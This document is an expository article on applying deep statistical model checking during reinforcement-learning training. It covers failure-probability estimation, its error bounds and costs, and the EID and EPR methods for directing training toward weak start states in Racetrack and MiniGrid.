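# Statistical model checking inside the training loop of reinforcement-learning agents

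## Start states, failure probabilities and the training loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action, the state of the agent's surroundings changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is one run of the task, and a start state is a state from which an episode can begin. Training normally aims for a high average reward over many episodes. An agent can achieve this and still fail most of the time from particular start states, because its successes from other start states outweigh those failures.

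Statistical model checking is one way to find such start states. It simulates the system many times, counts how often a stated property holds (such as "the car reaches the goal without crashing"), and uses the count to estimate the property's probability, with a bound on the error. Researchers first applied it to neural-network agents that had finished training. Soon afterwards they began to pause training at intervals, run the same check, and give the agent more practice where it did badly. Researchers have not yet established whether this practice makes the worst start states safer or only changes where the failures occur.

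### States, policies and probabilities

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and an initial distribution, which gives the probability of each start state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each transition.

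An MDP leaves open which action to take. A policy settles that: π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and a deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. Once a policy makes the choices, only chance remains, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example with a four-state task. In one state, the policy picks the action UP with probability 0.3, and UP leads to a certain neighbouring state with probability 0.2. The chain therefore makes that move with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If other actions could lead to the same neighbour, one would add their products to 0.06.

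The goal probability of a state is the probability that the chain, started there, reaches the goal without first ending in failure. Its failure probability is the probability that the chain ends in an unsafe state. The two can add up to less than one because some runs reach neither the goal nor an unsafe state.

Ordinary training maximises something else, the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

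G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 adds about 91 to the return if it arrives at step 10 and about 61 if it arrives at step 50. A policy with a high expected return therefore succeeds often and quickly.

### Deep Q-learning

Most agents in this line of work learn by deep Q-learning or a close variant. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return from taking that action in that state and then following the policy. Given the best achievable Q-values, an agent can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest one. A table can hold all the Q-values for a tiny task, but for larger tasks a neural network estimates them from a description of the state.

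After action a takes the agent from state s to s′ with reward r, training compares the network's estimate Q(s, a) with the target r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′). The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and Q′ is a copy of the network that is updated more slowly to keep the target steady. The difference between the estimate and the target is the prediction error, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its square.

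With probability ε the agent acts at random, because if it always took the action with the highest current estimate, it would never discover better ones. In the Saarland University master's thesis *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*, Meerkamp (2020) started ε at 0.95 and multiplied it by 0.999 after every episode until it reached 0.05, which takes roughly 2,900 episodes.

Consecutive transitions within an episode are similar, and learning from them in order is unstable, so the agent stores transitions in a replay buffer and learns from random draws. Prioritised replay, a common refinement, draws each transition with probability proportional to its priority. To compute the priority, a small constant is added to the size of the transition's prediction error, and the sum is raised to a power α. This power controls the strength of prioritisation, from none at α = 0, where every transition is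 equally likely, to full at α = 1. Because the error measures how badly the network predicts a transition rather than how badly the agent performs there, a crash that the network already predicts correctly has a small error and is drawn less often.

### Racetrack and MiniGrid

Nearly all the evidence comes from two small navigation tasks. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) uses both and extends a 2021 conference paper that used only one.

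In Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game, a car drives on a grid whose cells are free, wall or goal line. The state is the car's position and velocity, each with a horizontal and a vertical component. At every step the agent adds −1, 0 or 1 to each component of the velocity, which gives nine actions, and the car then moves in a straight line by its new velocity. The car crashes if its path meets a wall, unless it reaches the goal line first, in which case it wins. The road is slippery, so with a fixed probability, called the noise, the chosen acceleration does not happen and the car keeps its old velocity.

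Noise makes speed dangerous because braking can fail. A car moving straight ahead at three cells per step needs three successful braking actions to stop, and without noise it covers three more cells before it does. At 50% noise, each braking action fails once on average before it works, and the expected stopping distance rises to nine cells. The 2021 and 2023 experiments used 50% noise on two maps, Barto-big and River, and 10% on a third, Maze, which has long, narrow corridors. River and Maze also contain dead ends, where the car has to drive away from the goal before it can approach it.

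The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash, −5 for standing still without accelerating, and 0 otherwise. Each episode starts at velocity zero on a free cell chosen uniformly at random. Each free cell therefore contains exactly one start state and forms its own region, a set of start states that the method treats as one unit.

The agent in MiniGrid has no momentum. It occupies one cell, faces one of four directions, and can turn left, turn right or move one cell forward. Six obstacles start on random empty cells, and at each step every obstacle moves to a random empty cell next to it. The agent loses if it moves into a wall or an obstacle. The reward is 1 for the goal, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and a discount factor again favours speed. The network receives the contents of the whole grid and the number of steps taken so far. The hard places are the narrow passages, where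 obstacles are difficult to get past, and the cells furthest from the goal.

Here too, each cell is a region, but a much larger one than in Racetrack. It includes every direction the agent might face and every arrangement of the six obstacles, and the method tests a single representative state for each region.

In both tasks, a run can continue without success or failure. Obstacles in MiniGrid move only to empty cells, so an agent that turns on the spot forever never fails, despite never reaching the goal. In Racetrack, as Meerkamp observes, standing still is the policy with the best worst case. A low failure probability is therefore weak evidence that an agent performs well, and the probability of reaching the goal is more informative.

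### Checking a trained network

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues introduced deep statistical model checking (DSMC) in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). They let a trained network choose the actions in an MDP and applied statistical model checking to the resulting Markov chain. In Racetrack, the car starts on a chosen cell at velocity zero, the network picks an action at every step, each action takes effect with some probability, and the simulator records whether the run reaches the goal. After enough runs, the share of successes estimates the goal probability from that cell. Repeating this for every free cell gives a map of where the policy is strong and where it is weak.

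DSMC only asks the network for an action, so the network's internal complexity does not matter much. Unlike an exact calculation, it does not need to hold all the states in memory. Gross and Spieker build every state that a policy can reach and then compute the probability without sampling error. For a grid with one agent and two moving obstacles, their model had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions. Building and checking it took 1,325 seconds and produced a single result, a 0.84 probability of a collision within 100 steps. DSMC only estimates the probability, but it still works when such a model would be too large to build.

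These maps showed weaknesses that average return had hidden. Meerkamp reproduces a case from the DSMC work in which a network was trained on Barto-big at 20% noise. Its average return was about the same after 90,000 episodes as after 70,000, so judging by the learning curve, the later network was at least as good. Goal probability over the whole map had risen, but in an area near the start of the track it had fallen below 0.25. In another case, on a ring-shaped map, all training episodes began on the starting line. The agent happened to find the goal by the lower route first, kept using it, and learned nothing about the upper part of the ring. The learning curve did not show this gap either.

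Meerkamp illustrates why the average misses such things with a hypothetical map of 90 easy positions and 10 hard ones. If every agent always succeeds from the easy positions, every agent has an average goal probability of at least 90%, even an agent that never succeeds from a hard one. The problem comes from averaging over start states, so it would remain even if training maximised goal probability itself.

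### Why goal probability makes a poor reward

Training on goal probability would at least remove the mismatch between what the agent learns to maximise and what its designers want. Suppose a slow route always reaches the goal in 40 steps, while a fast route takes 10 steps and ends in a crash one time in ten. With the Racetrack rewards and γ = 0.99, the expected return is about 68 for the slow route and about 78 for the fast one, so training favours the fast route even though it is less likely to reach the goal.

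A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting, would in theory solve this, because the expected return would equal the probability of reaching the goal. But this reward is extremely sparse, so the agent has nothing to learn from until an episode reaches the goal, which can take very long in a large state space. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* describes this problem as well known and trains on the 100 and −50 rewards as a proxy.

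Sparsity may not be the only problem, though. When Meerkamp tried the 1-or-0 reward on a small Racetrack map at 50% noise, the agent learned to drive reasonably well, then lost the ability completely over a few thousand episodes and never recovered it. In one test without noise, the car moved left and right for 30 steps and visited only five positions. In another, it started one cell from the goal and drove away. DSMC could not help at that point because every cell had a goal probability close to zero, so none stood out as needing more practice.

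Meerkamp's explanation is that the Q-values are too similar without a discount. Neighbouring states usually have similar goal probabilities, and so do most of the actions in any one state, so a small error in the network's estimates can give the wrong action the highest value. Discounting separates the values because each step closer to the goal increases them slightly. This fits a further experiment with the ordinary rewards and a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, in which training succeeded at 50% noise but failed at 0%, where the task should be easier but the Q-values are closer together. Meerkamp also tried to prevent the loops by forbidding the car to return to an earlier state, then to repeat an action in the same state, then to revisit a position, but training collapsed each time. His explanation is plausible but not settled, because the evidence is a handful of learning curves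 and he could not say why the estimates sometimes drop close to the goal.

One might instead keep the ordinary rewards and make crashes cost more. In the example of the two routes, a crash penalty of a little over 160 would be enough to make the slow, safe route the better one. But the same penalty applies from every start state, including those where success is far from certain. Suppose the policy reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise crashes after the same number of steps, and let C be the size of the crash penalty. Attempting the drive has a positive expected return only if 100p is greater than C(1 − p), that is, if

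p > C / (100 + C)

Driving in circles has a return of zero, because the −5 penalty applies only to a car that stands still. Trying to reach the goal is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one third at C = 50, 62% at C = 160, and 90% at C = 900. Early in training the chance of success is low almost everywhere, and a policy that has settled into circling gathers little experience that could raise it. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports that the policy does learn to drive in circles when crash penalties are high. The paper uses the rewards that gave ordinary deep Q-learning the best performance in experiments. Deriving the reward automatically from a formal statement of the property does not help either. For "reach the goal and avoid unsafe states", that technique produces the same kind of reward, which is positive at the goal, negative for a violation and zero elsewhere.

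### Feeding the results back into training

If the reward must stay fixed, one can still change which situations the agent trains on. Meerkamp studied this in his thesis, submitted in December 2020, six months after DSMC was presented. He trained an ordinary agent until its learning curve levelled off, then alternated between a DSMC analysis of every free cell and 1,000 more training episodes. After each analysis, he started more episodes from cells with low goal probability and reused stored experience from those cells more often. He wanted to improve the poor areas "while keeping the performance in the good ones intact". The procedure does not guarantee that the good areas stay intact, because a single network chooses the actions for all start states, and adjusting it for one can alter its choices for the others.

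The 2021 conference paper, which Meerkamp co-wrote with his supervisors and others, named the pauses "evaluation stages". It turned the two uses of the results into separate methods, evaluation-based initial distribution (EID) for choosing start states and evaluation-based prioritised replay (EPR) for reusing experience. It also widened the choice of measure, so that the result for a region can be its expected return or its goal probability, rescaled where necessary to run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

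An evaluation stage can use goal probability even though it fails as a reward, because the stage only has to count successes, not supply a learning signal at every step. The network's updates still use the 100 and −50 rewards. Goal probability affects training only indirectly, through the choice of which episodes to run and which experience to replay. Shielding, by contrast, blocks unsafe actions while the agent learns and, as *DSMC Evaluation Stages* points out, needs a model of the task in advance. An agent with evaluation stages can still crash during training, and it needs only a simulator that can start an episode in any state the evaluation selects.

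## How accurately a failure probability can be estimated during training

An evaluation stage estimates a goal probability from a limited number of runs, so the estimate differs by chance from the true probability. A region with an unlucky series of runs then receives training episodes it does not need, and a weak region with a lucky series receives too few. More runs make such mistakes less common but slow the evaluation.

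### From a count to an error bound

For a single state, the estimate is the number of successful runs divided by the number of runs, n. The same formula estimates the failure probability if one counts the runs that end in an unsafe state. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, also known in this field as the Okamoto bound, limits how often the two differ by more than an error e:

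P(|p̂ − p| > e) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to k, the error probability one is willing to accept, and solving for n gives the number of runs:

n = ln(2/k) / (2e²)

At e = k = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.005, which rounds up to 738 runs. If 600 of them reach the goal, the estimate is 0.81, and the true goal probability is between 0.76 and 0.86 with 95% confidence.

The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the error e, so reducing e from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the number by 25, to 18,445. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra runs. Reducing k from 5% to 0.5% raises the number only from 738 to 1,199. The formula includes neither the number of states in the task nor the size of the network, so a larger task does not need more runs per state.

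The bound assumes that the runs are independent, that they all use the same policy and start state, and that their number does not depend on the results. Each run also has to end. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), explain that guarantees are much harder to obtain when a property has no time limit, because there must be some basis for stopping a run that has not yet succeeded. One earlier algorithm would have had to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update, even on a system with 12 states.

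A step limit avoids this difficulty but slightly changes what is measured. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces RARE, a method that adds restarts from previously visited states to evaluation stages. Training episodes in the paper last at most 100 steps in Racetrack and 200 in MiniGrid. If the evaluation runs have the same limits, a car still circling at step 100 counts as not having reached the goal. The runs then estimate the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps, which cannot be higher than the probability without a limit.

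The same inequality applies to the return, but the number of runs depends on the error relative to the range of possible returns. For a range of width w, it is w² · ln(2/k) / (2e²). RARE's Racetrack rewards are 100 for the goal and −20 for a crash, so w is 120. During training, the method allows an error of 4 in the return, which requires 1,660 runs per state under the plain bound, more than twice the number needed to estimate the goal probability at e = 0.05.

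### Exact intervals and sequential tests

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent quantities with a limited range, so it gives wider intervals than necessary for runs that have only two outcomes. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares it with intervals made for counting successes. The paper estimates the individual transition probabilities of an unknown MDP, but the statistical problem is the same as estimating a goal probability, because both estimate an unknown probability from the number of successes in independent trials.

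The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of p compatible with the observed count. At its lower end, a count at least that high has probability k/2, and at its upper end, a count at least that low has probability k/2. The Wilson score interval with continuity correction is based on a normal approximation, and the correction widens it slightly. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, both intervals contain the true p with at least the stated confidence, whatever its value.

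The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are widest when half the runs succeed, so this is the case to plan for. Even then, each needs only about 400 runs for an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 738. Their advantage is greater when most runs succeed. If 701 of 738 runs reach the goal, Hoeffding's inequality places the goal probability between 90% and 100%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 93% to 96.5%. Meggendorfer and colleagues find that the Wilson interval is narrower near one half and the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower near 0 and 1, which makes Clopper–Pearson the better choice for rare failures. Either interval adds almost no computing time.

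The usual textbook interval at 95% confidence is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Its width shrinks to zero when every run succeeds, even though failure may still be possible. Meggendorfer and colleagues reject it because its actual confidence can fall below the stated level, particularly with few samples.

All these methods fix the number of runs in advance. A sequential test instead checks the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The classic version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which decides between two claims, for example that a state's goal probability is at least 0.8 or that it is at most 0.7. The test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.7 after each success and by 0.2/0.3 after each failure, and stops when the score goes above 19 or below 1/19. These limits keep the probability of each kind of mistake at about 5%.

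The test ends quickly in clear cases. By the standard approximation, it takes about 28 runs on average if the true goal probability is 0.95, about 12 if it is 0.3, and about 160 if it is 0.75, where neither claim is correct. This would suit an evaluation stage that only had to separate weak regions from strong ones. However, EID and EPR set their priorities from a numerical value for each region, and this test returns only a decision between two claims. Recomputing an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stopping when the result looks good is not valid either, because each extra check gives a lucky series of runs another chance to pass.

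### The cost of an evaluation stage

At each evaluation stage, RARE tests the task's original start states and an archive of states visited during training. It uses e = k = 0.05 for goal probability during training and e = 0.01 for the final evaluation. On the River map, the archive holds 127 states. If every test follows the plain bound, each state needs 738 runs, so one stage needs about 94,000, while the agent trains for only 10,000 episodes between stages. The figure is about 111,000 runs on Maze, which has 151 archived states; about 215,000 on a larger map called Hansen-bigger, which has 292; and about 12,500 on MiniGrid, which has only 17.

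These totals are calculated from the published settings, because Gros and colleagues do not report the number of runs or how long evaluation took. The totals leave out the original start states, so the plain bound would require somewhat more runs. The actual number may still be lower, because the published settings include the error and confidence but not the sampling procedure. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, the River archive would need about 51,000 runs per stage in the worst case, which is still five times the number of training episodes.

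Testing every cell would require many more runs. The paper lists 99,764 states for River, which equals 509 × 14², and lets a competing method archive up to 509 states on this map. River therefore probably has 509 usable cells, each combined with 196 possible velocities. EID and EPR treat every free cell as a region, so the plain bound would require about 376,000 runs per stage on a map of this size.

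However, an evaluation run needs far less network computation than a training episode. During training, RARE updates the network every four steps using 512 stored transitions, an average of 128 transitions per step. For each transition, the computer runs both the network and its slowly updated copy, then calculates how to adjust the weights. Each step of an evaluation run uses the network only once. As a result, 94,000 evaluation runs need less network computation than 1,000 training episodes of the same length. Evaluation runs are also easy to spread over many processors because the policy does not change during them.

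This may be why Müller, who later co-wrote the RARE paper, describes the training time as adequate in a bachelor's thesis on evaluation stages (2022). The calculation does not reduce the simulator's work, which still includes more than nine runs for every training episode on River. In Racetrack, a simulated step takes a few additions and a check for walls. In a detailed simulation of traffic or a robot's body, each step could take far longer than a query to a small network, and evaluation could then take most of the total time.

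### Confidence in many states at once

A 95% guarantee for each state separately is weaker than a 95% guarantee for all states at once. If each of 127 independent estimates had exactly a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.05, about six would be off by that much on average, and the probability that none were would be about 0.15%.

Hoeffding's inequality overstates the chance of error. With 738 runs and a true goal probability of one half, it gives an upper bound of 5% on the chance of an error above 0.05. The actual chance is about 0.7%, and it falls quickly as the goal probability moves towards 0 or 1. Even so, if all 127 states had a goal probability of one half, the chance that every estimate was within 0.05 of the true value would be only about 43%.

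The standard remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one estimate misses is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. Dividing the permitted 5% equally among the states gives each an error probability of 0.05/127, for which the formula gives 1,707 runs per state. This number grows logarithmically with the number of states, so doubling the states would add only about 139 runs to each.

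| Guarantee at 95% confidence | Runs per state | Runs for 127 states |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 0.10, each state separately | 185 | 23,495 |
| Error of 0.05, each state separately | 738 | 93,726 |
| Error of 0.05, all states together | 1,707 | 216,789 |
| Error of 0.01, each state separately | 18,445 | 2,342,515 |

Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that when the estimates are independent, multiplying their probabilities of being correct improves on the union bound, which adds their probabilities of being wrong. Runs from different start states are independent once the policy is fixed, so this applies here, but it saves only five runs per state. Switching to an exact binomial interval saves more, reducing the 1,707 runs to about 1,260.

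Whether joint confidence is worth the extra runs depends on what the estimates are for. Separate guarantees are probably enough for choosing where to train next, because a few wrong estimates waste some episodes and the next stage can correct them. A claim about worst-region success, the lowest goal probability over all regions, needs joint confidence because one bad estimate can make the claim false.

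The lowest estimate is also biased downward. Suppose that all 127 states have a true goal probability of 0.9. The lowest estimate will average about 0.87 with 738 runs per state and about 0.78 with 50. Each state's estimate is correct on average, but the lowest one tends to come from a state whose runs happened to reach the goal less often than expected. In general, the average value of the lowest estimate cannot exceed the true lowest probability, and it is usually below it.

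This bias can make extra training look effective when it is not. If training concentrates on the state with the lowest estimate in an evaluation stage, that state's next estimate will probably be higher even if the agent has learned nothing, because the bad luck in the first estimate is unlikely to repeat. A fair comparison needs fresh runs of the old policy from that state, not the runs used to select the state.

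Regions with many start states introduce an error in the opposite direction. In MiniGrid, the error bound applies only to the representative state, and other start states in the region may have a much lower goal probability. Drawing a new start state from the region for every run would make the bound apply to the region's average goal probability without requiring more runs, but a dangerous arrangement of obstacles could still go unnoticed in that average.

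### Rare failures

An error of 0.05 is small for a state with a goal probability of one half but large for one where the policy fails once in a thousand runs. Such a state has a 48% chance of producing no failures in 738 runs, which would give it the same estimate as a state where the policy never fails.

A series of n runs without a failure still puts an upper limit on the failure probability f. The chance of such a series is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. Zero failures in 738 runs therefore rule out failure probabilities above about 0.4% at 95% confidence. Ruling out probabilities above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out those above one in ten thousand takes about 30,000.

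Estimating a small probability takes more runs than bounding it. Estimating a failure probability of one in a thousand to within half its value takes roughly 15,000 runs by the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality would require 7.4 million for the same error of 0.0005, because it does not account for how little the outcome varies when failures are rare. RARE's 738 runs per state can therefore show which states the policy handles badly, but they cannot distinguish a failure probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

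*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato and others, describes a way to find rare failures with far fewer runs. A well-trained agent seldom fails, so its own runs provide few examples of where it is weak. Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used those failures to train a predictor that estimates, from an episode's initial conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. They then tested the strong agent mainly where the predictor gave a high probability of failure. Their experiments used agents that drove in simulation and agents that controlled a simulated humanoid body.

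Finding a failure with this method took 198 times fewer episodes than with random testing in one comparison and 3,100 times fewer in another. Estimating the failure probability took 750 runs instead of 11,000 in one case and 15,000 instead of 510,000 in another. The saving is smaller for estimation because one failure shows that an agent can fail, but estimating the probability also requires measuring how often it fails.

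Testing mainly in dangerous conditions would normally make the agent look worse than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result by the normal probability of its initial conditions divided by their probability of being selected for the test. Suppose 1% of initial conditions have a failure probability of 10% and the rest never lead to failure, so the overall failure probability is 0.001. If half of the test runs begin in the dangerous 1%, a failure occurs about once in 20 runs instead of once in 1,000. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the weighted average over all runs is again 0.001.

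This estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as every start state that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. However, the method needs an accurate predictor to save runs. If a strong agent fails in a way that its earlier versions never did, the predictor will direct few tests to the start states that lead to this failure, and most test series will give an estimate that is too low. The large savings in runs in the published comparisons suggest that the strong agents' failures resembled those of their earlier versions, but this might not be true for other tasks.

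Evaluation stages would provide suitable data for such a predictor, since each one records successes and failures of a weaker version of the same policy. The predictor could help within a large region, as in MiniGrid, by picking out the dangerous arrangements of obstacles. It would not help with a single Racetrack cell, which has only one start state, because whether a run crashes or succeeds there depends on which accelerations fail along the way.

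Importance splitting addresses chance within a run. It breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and restarts the simulation from runs that have reached the next step. If a car must enter a corridor too fast and then miss two chances to brake before it crashes, and each step has a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, the crash probability is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A few hundred runs per step can estimate each factor. Gros and colleagues compare RARE's restarts to this technique but note that, unlike RARE, importance splitting assumes knowledge of the state space. In a NeurIPS 2020 paper, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues present a single simulation method that both finds failures and estimates how often they occur in safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles.

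### Estimates age as training continues

Every bound in this section applies only to the policy that produced the runs. When training resumes, the network's weights change and the bound no longer applies to the agent. In RARE, a Racetrack agent can go through up to 250,000 updates between evaluation stages, because it trains for 10,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, with an update every four steps. RARE uses the results of each stage to guide training throughout this period, although they describe the policy only as it was at the start.

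An estimate made for an earlier policy may be too high or too low for the current one, because policies can get worse during training. Uesato and colleagues found that robustness does not rise steadily over training, and in Racetrack the Barto-big network became worse in one area late in training. If policies only improved, an old estimate would at least give a safe lower limit on performance. More runs of the old policy cannot show whether its estimate is too high or too low for the current one.

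Training episodes provide newer data, but their success rate cannot replace the test. The agent still chooses a random action with a probability of at least 0.05 at each step, so about four out of five 30-step episodes contain at least one random action. The network also changes during the episodes, so the success rate describes a mixture of slightly different policies, all with random actions added. There may also be few episodes from any particular state. A drop in the success rate could still indicate that a region needs testing again.

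Another possibility is off-policy evaluation, which estimates the performance of a new policy from the runs of an older one. The usual technique weights each old run by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to choose the same actions. This works poorly for agents that always take the action with the highest Q-value. If the new policy would choose a different action at any point in a run, that run's weight is zero, and the old runs contain no information about what would have happened after the new action.

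In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) use a complete model of the task instead of repeated runs. For every state, they calculate the probability of staying safe if the policy makes the best possible choice everywhere, and the probability if it makes the worst. They then look up the policy's actual choices in the states where the decision matters most for safety, remove the alternatives from the model, and recalculate both probabilities. The gap between the two narrows with each round. If the lower probability for a state is already above the required level, the policy is safe from that state in the model, with no sampling error.

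Although Pranger and colleagues designed the method for trained agents, its lower bounds would go out of date more slowly during training than estimates from runs. The bounds assume the worst about every decision not yet looked up, so they hold for any later policy that makes the same choices in the states already examined. Checking whether a policy does so takes one network query per state instead of hundreds of runs. However, the method needs the transition probabilities of the whole task, which evaluation stages were designed to work without.

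With simulation alone, testing more often and accepting a larger error reduces the ageing of estimates. Each state needs 185 runs at an error of 0.10, so four stages at that error need about as many runs as one at 0.05. On River, the agent could be tested every 2,500 episodes instead of every 10,000 for the same 94,000 runs. Less frequent, more precise tests make sense if goal probabilities change slowly, but more frequent tests would catch a sudden drop earlier. Gros and colleagues test every 10,000 episodes on every map, so their experiments do not compare how the two schedules affect training.

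## Directing training towards weak start states

EID, which chooses start states, and EPR, which reuses stored experience, both run inside the same training loop.

### The training loop

For the first P episodes there is no evaluation. Start states come from the task's own initial distribution, and the agent learns as it would in ordinary training. Training then pauses for the first evaluation stage. The method tests the current policy from one representative start state in each region, which gives the region's evaluation value E, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). It computes new priorities from these values, and the agent trains under them for L more episodes. The next evaluation stage replaces the priorities, and the cycle repeats until there have been N evaluation stages, each followed by L episodes. The total number of training episodes is therefore

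M = P + N × L

In the Racetrack experiments of *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, P and L are both 10,000 and N is 10, which gives 110,000 episodes. The MiniGrid experiments have only three evaluation stages and 40,000 episodes.

The initial P episodes make the first evaluation informative. A new agent fails from almost everywhere, so every region would get nearly the same value and the priorities would change very little. The drawback of waiting is that the agent's rate of random actions reaches its minimum after about 3,000 episodes, so by the first evaluation stage the agent mostly repeats what it has learned. If it has not yet found the way out of a dead end, it depends on rare random actions to find one. Extra starts in the dead end give it more attempts but do not replace exploration, so Meerkamp kept the random actions.

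*DSMC Evaluation Stages* compares all methods with the same number of training episodes, M. It also fixes the random seeds so that the first P episodes are identical and the methods differ only from the first evaluation stage onwards. M excludes the evaluation runs, so the methods do not use equal simulator time.

According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), DSMC also needs a formal, executable model of the task, which its current implementation expects in JANI, a file format for such models. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* describes its approach as model-free, which is consistent with this requirement because the model is used to simulate the task, but the agent never uses its transition probabilities. A task that exists only as a physical machine would be much harder to evaluate this way, since someone would have to put the machine into each representative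 state hundreds of times.

### Choosing where episodes start

EID changes the probability that an episode starts in a given region. For region Jᵢ, the new probability is

p(Jᵢ) = (1 − E(Jᵢ) + c) · β(Jᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − E(Jⱼ) + c) · β(Jⱼ)

Here β(Jᵢ) is the region's original start probability and c is a small positive constant. The term 1 − E measures how far the region is from a perfect result, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. After selecting a region, the method picks a start state uniformly at random from the whole region, not just the representative.

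Suppose a task has three equally likely regions with evaluation values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30. Without the constant c, their weights are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.70, which add up to 0.95. The weakest region therefore receives 0.70/0.95, or 74%, of the episodes. With c = 0.2, the weights are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.90, and the weakest region's share falls to 58%.

| Evaluation value | Original share | EID without c | EID with c = 0.2 |
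|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 33% | 5% | 16% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 21% | 26% |
| 0.30 | 33% | 74% | 58% |

Over the 10,000 episodes between two stages, the constant raises the strongest region's share from about 530 episodes to about 1,610.

Meerkamp's formula and the 2021 version of EID lacked this constant, so a region where every evaluation run succeeded had a weight of zero and received no episodes until the next stage. Meanwhile, training on other regions kept changing the network, and the agent could lose what it had learned about that region, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The 2023 version added c and set it to 0.2 because experiments had shown that it made training more stable and prevented forgetting.

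The constant c also limits how strongly EID can concentrate training. The largest possible weight is 1 + c and the smallest is c, so with c = 0.2 and equally likely regions, no region can receive more than six times as many episodes as another. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes on a map of 500 cells, and always fails from one cell and succeeds from the rest. Without c, every episode would start in the failing cell. With c, about 119 would start there, compared with 20 under uniform starts, and each of the other cells would still receive almost 20. The agent therefore keeps training from cells where it already succeeds, but it may get too little practice from a single very difficult cell.

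The constant c also reduces the effect of sampling errors. Suppose two regions both have a true goal probability of 0.95, but their estimates are 0.90 and 1.00. Without c, their weights are 0.10 and 0, so the second region gets no training, purely by chance. With c = 0.2, the weights are 0.30 and 0.20.

A region with a high value still needs some episodes, because its value may not stay high. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that agents of this type change their preferred action in a large fraction of states within a few updates. Many of these changes may be harmless, since two actions can be almost equally good. But if a change causes failures in a region, EID cannot respond until the next stage.

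The priorities also depend on whether E measures goal probability or expected return. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* rescales expected return linearly. A cell from which the car always reaches the goal, but takes 50 steps, has a return of about 61. If the scale runs from the crash penalty of −50 to the goal reward of 100, this return becomes an evaluation value of 0.74, whereas the cell's goal probability is 1. With c = 0.2, the cell's weight is 0.46 based on return and 0.20 based on goal probability. Using return, EID would therefore start more than twice as many episodes there, relative to a cell of fixed weight, even though the policy never fails from it. A car that drives in circles has a goal probability of 0, but its return of zero becomes a value of one third on this scale. Goal probability is therefore the better measure for finding failures.

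### Reusing stored experience

EPR leaves the choice of start states alone. It changes how often the agent draws each stored transition from the replay buffer when it updates the network. A transition from an episode that began in region J has the priority

δ = (1 − E(J) + c)^α

where α has the same role as in ordinary prioritised replay. The buffer records the start region along with each transition, so the method can recalculate every priority after an evaluation stage. Before the first stage, all priorities are equal.

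Each transition takes the value of its start region because only start states have evaluation values. In Racetrack, the car has zero velocity in every start state but is moving in most stored transitions. To succeed from a start state, the agent must also act well in the states that follow, so learning from them helps improve the result.

The inherited value is a crude guide to which transitions need attention. An episode that begins in a weak corner may pass through one difficult bend and then follow a route the agent already handles well, yet all its transitions get the same high priority, including the easy ones near the goal. Meerkamp's thesis calls this approach start prioritisation and distinguishes it from position prioritisation, in which a transition takes the value of the map cell where the car is at that moment. But that value comes from runs that start in the cell at a standstill,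 and a car that can start safely from a cell may still crash if it crosses the same cell at four cells per step.

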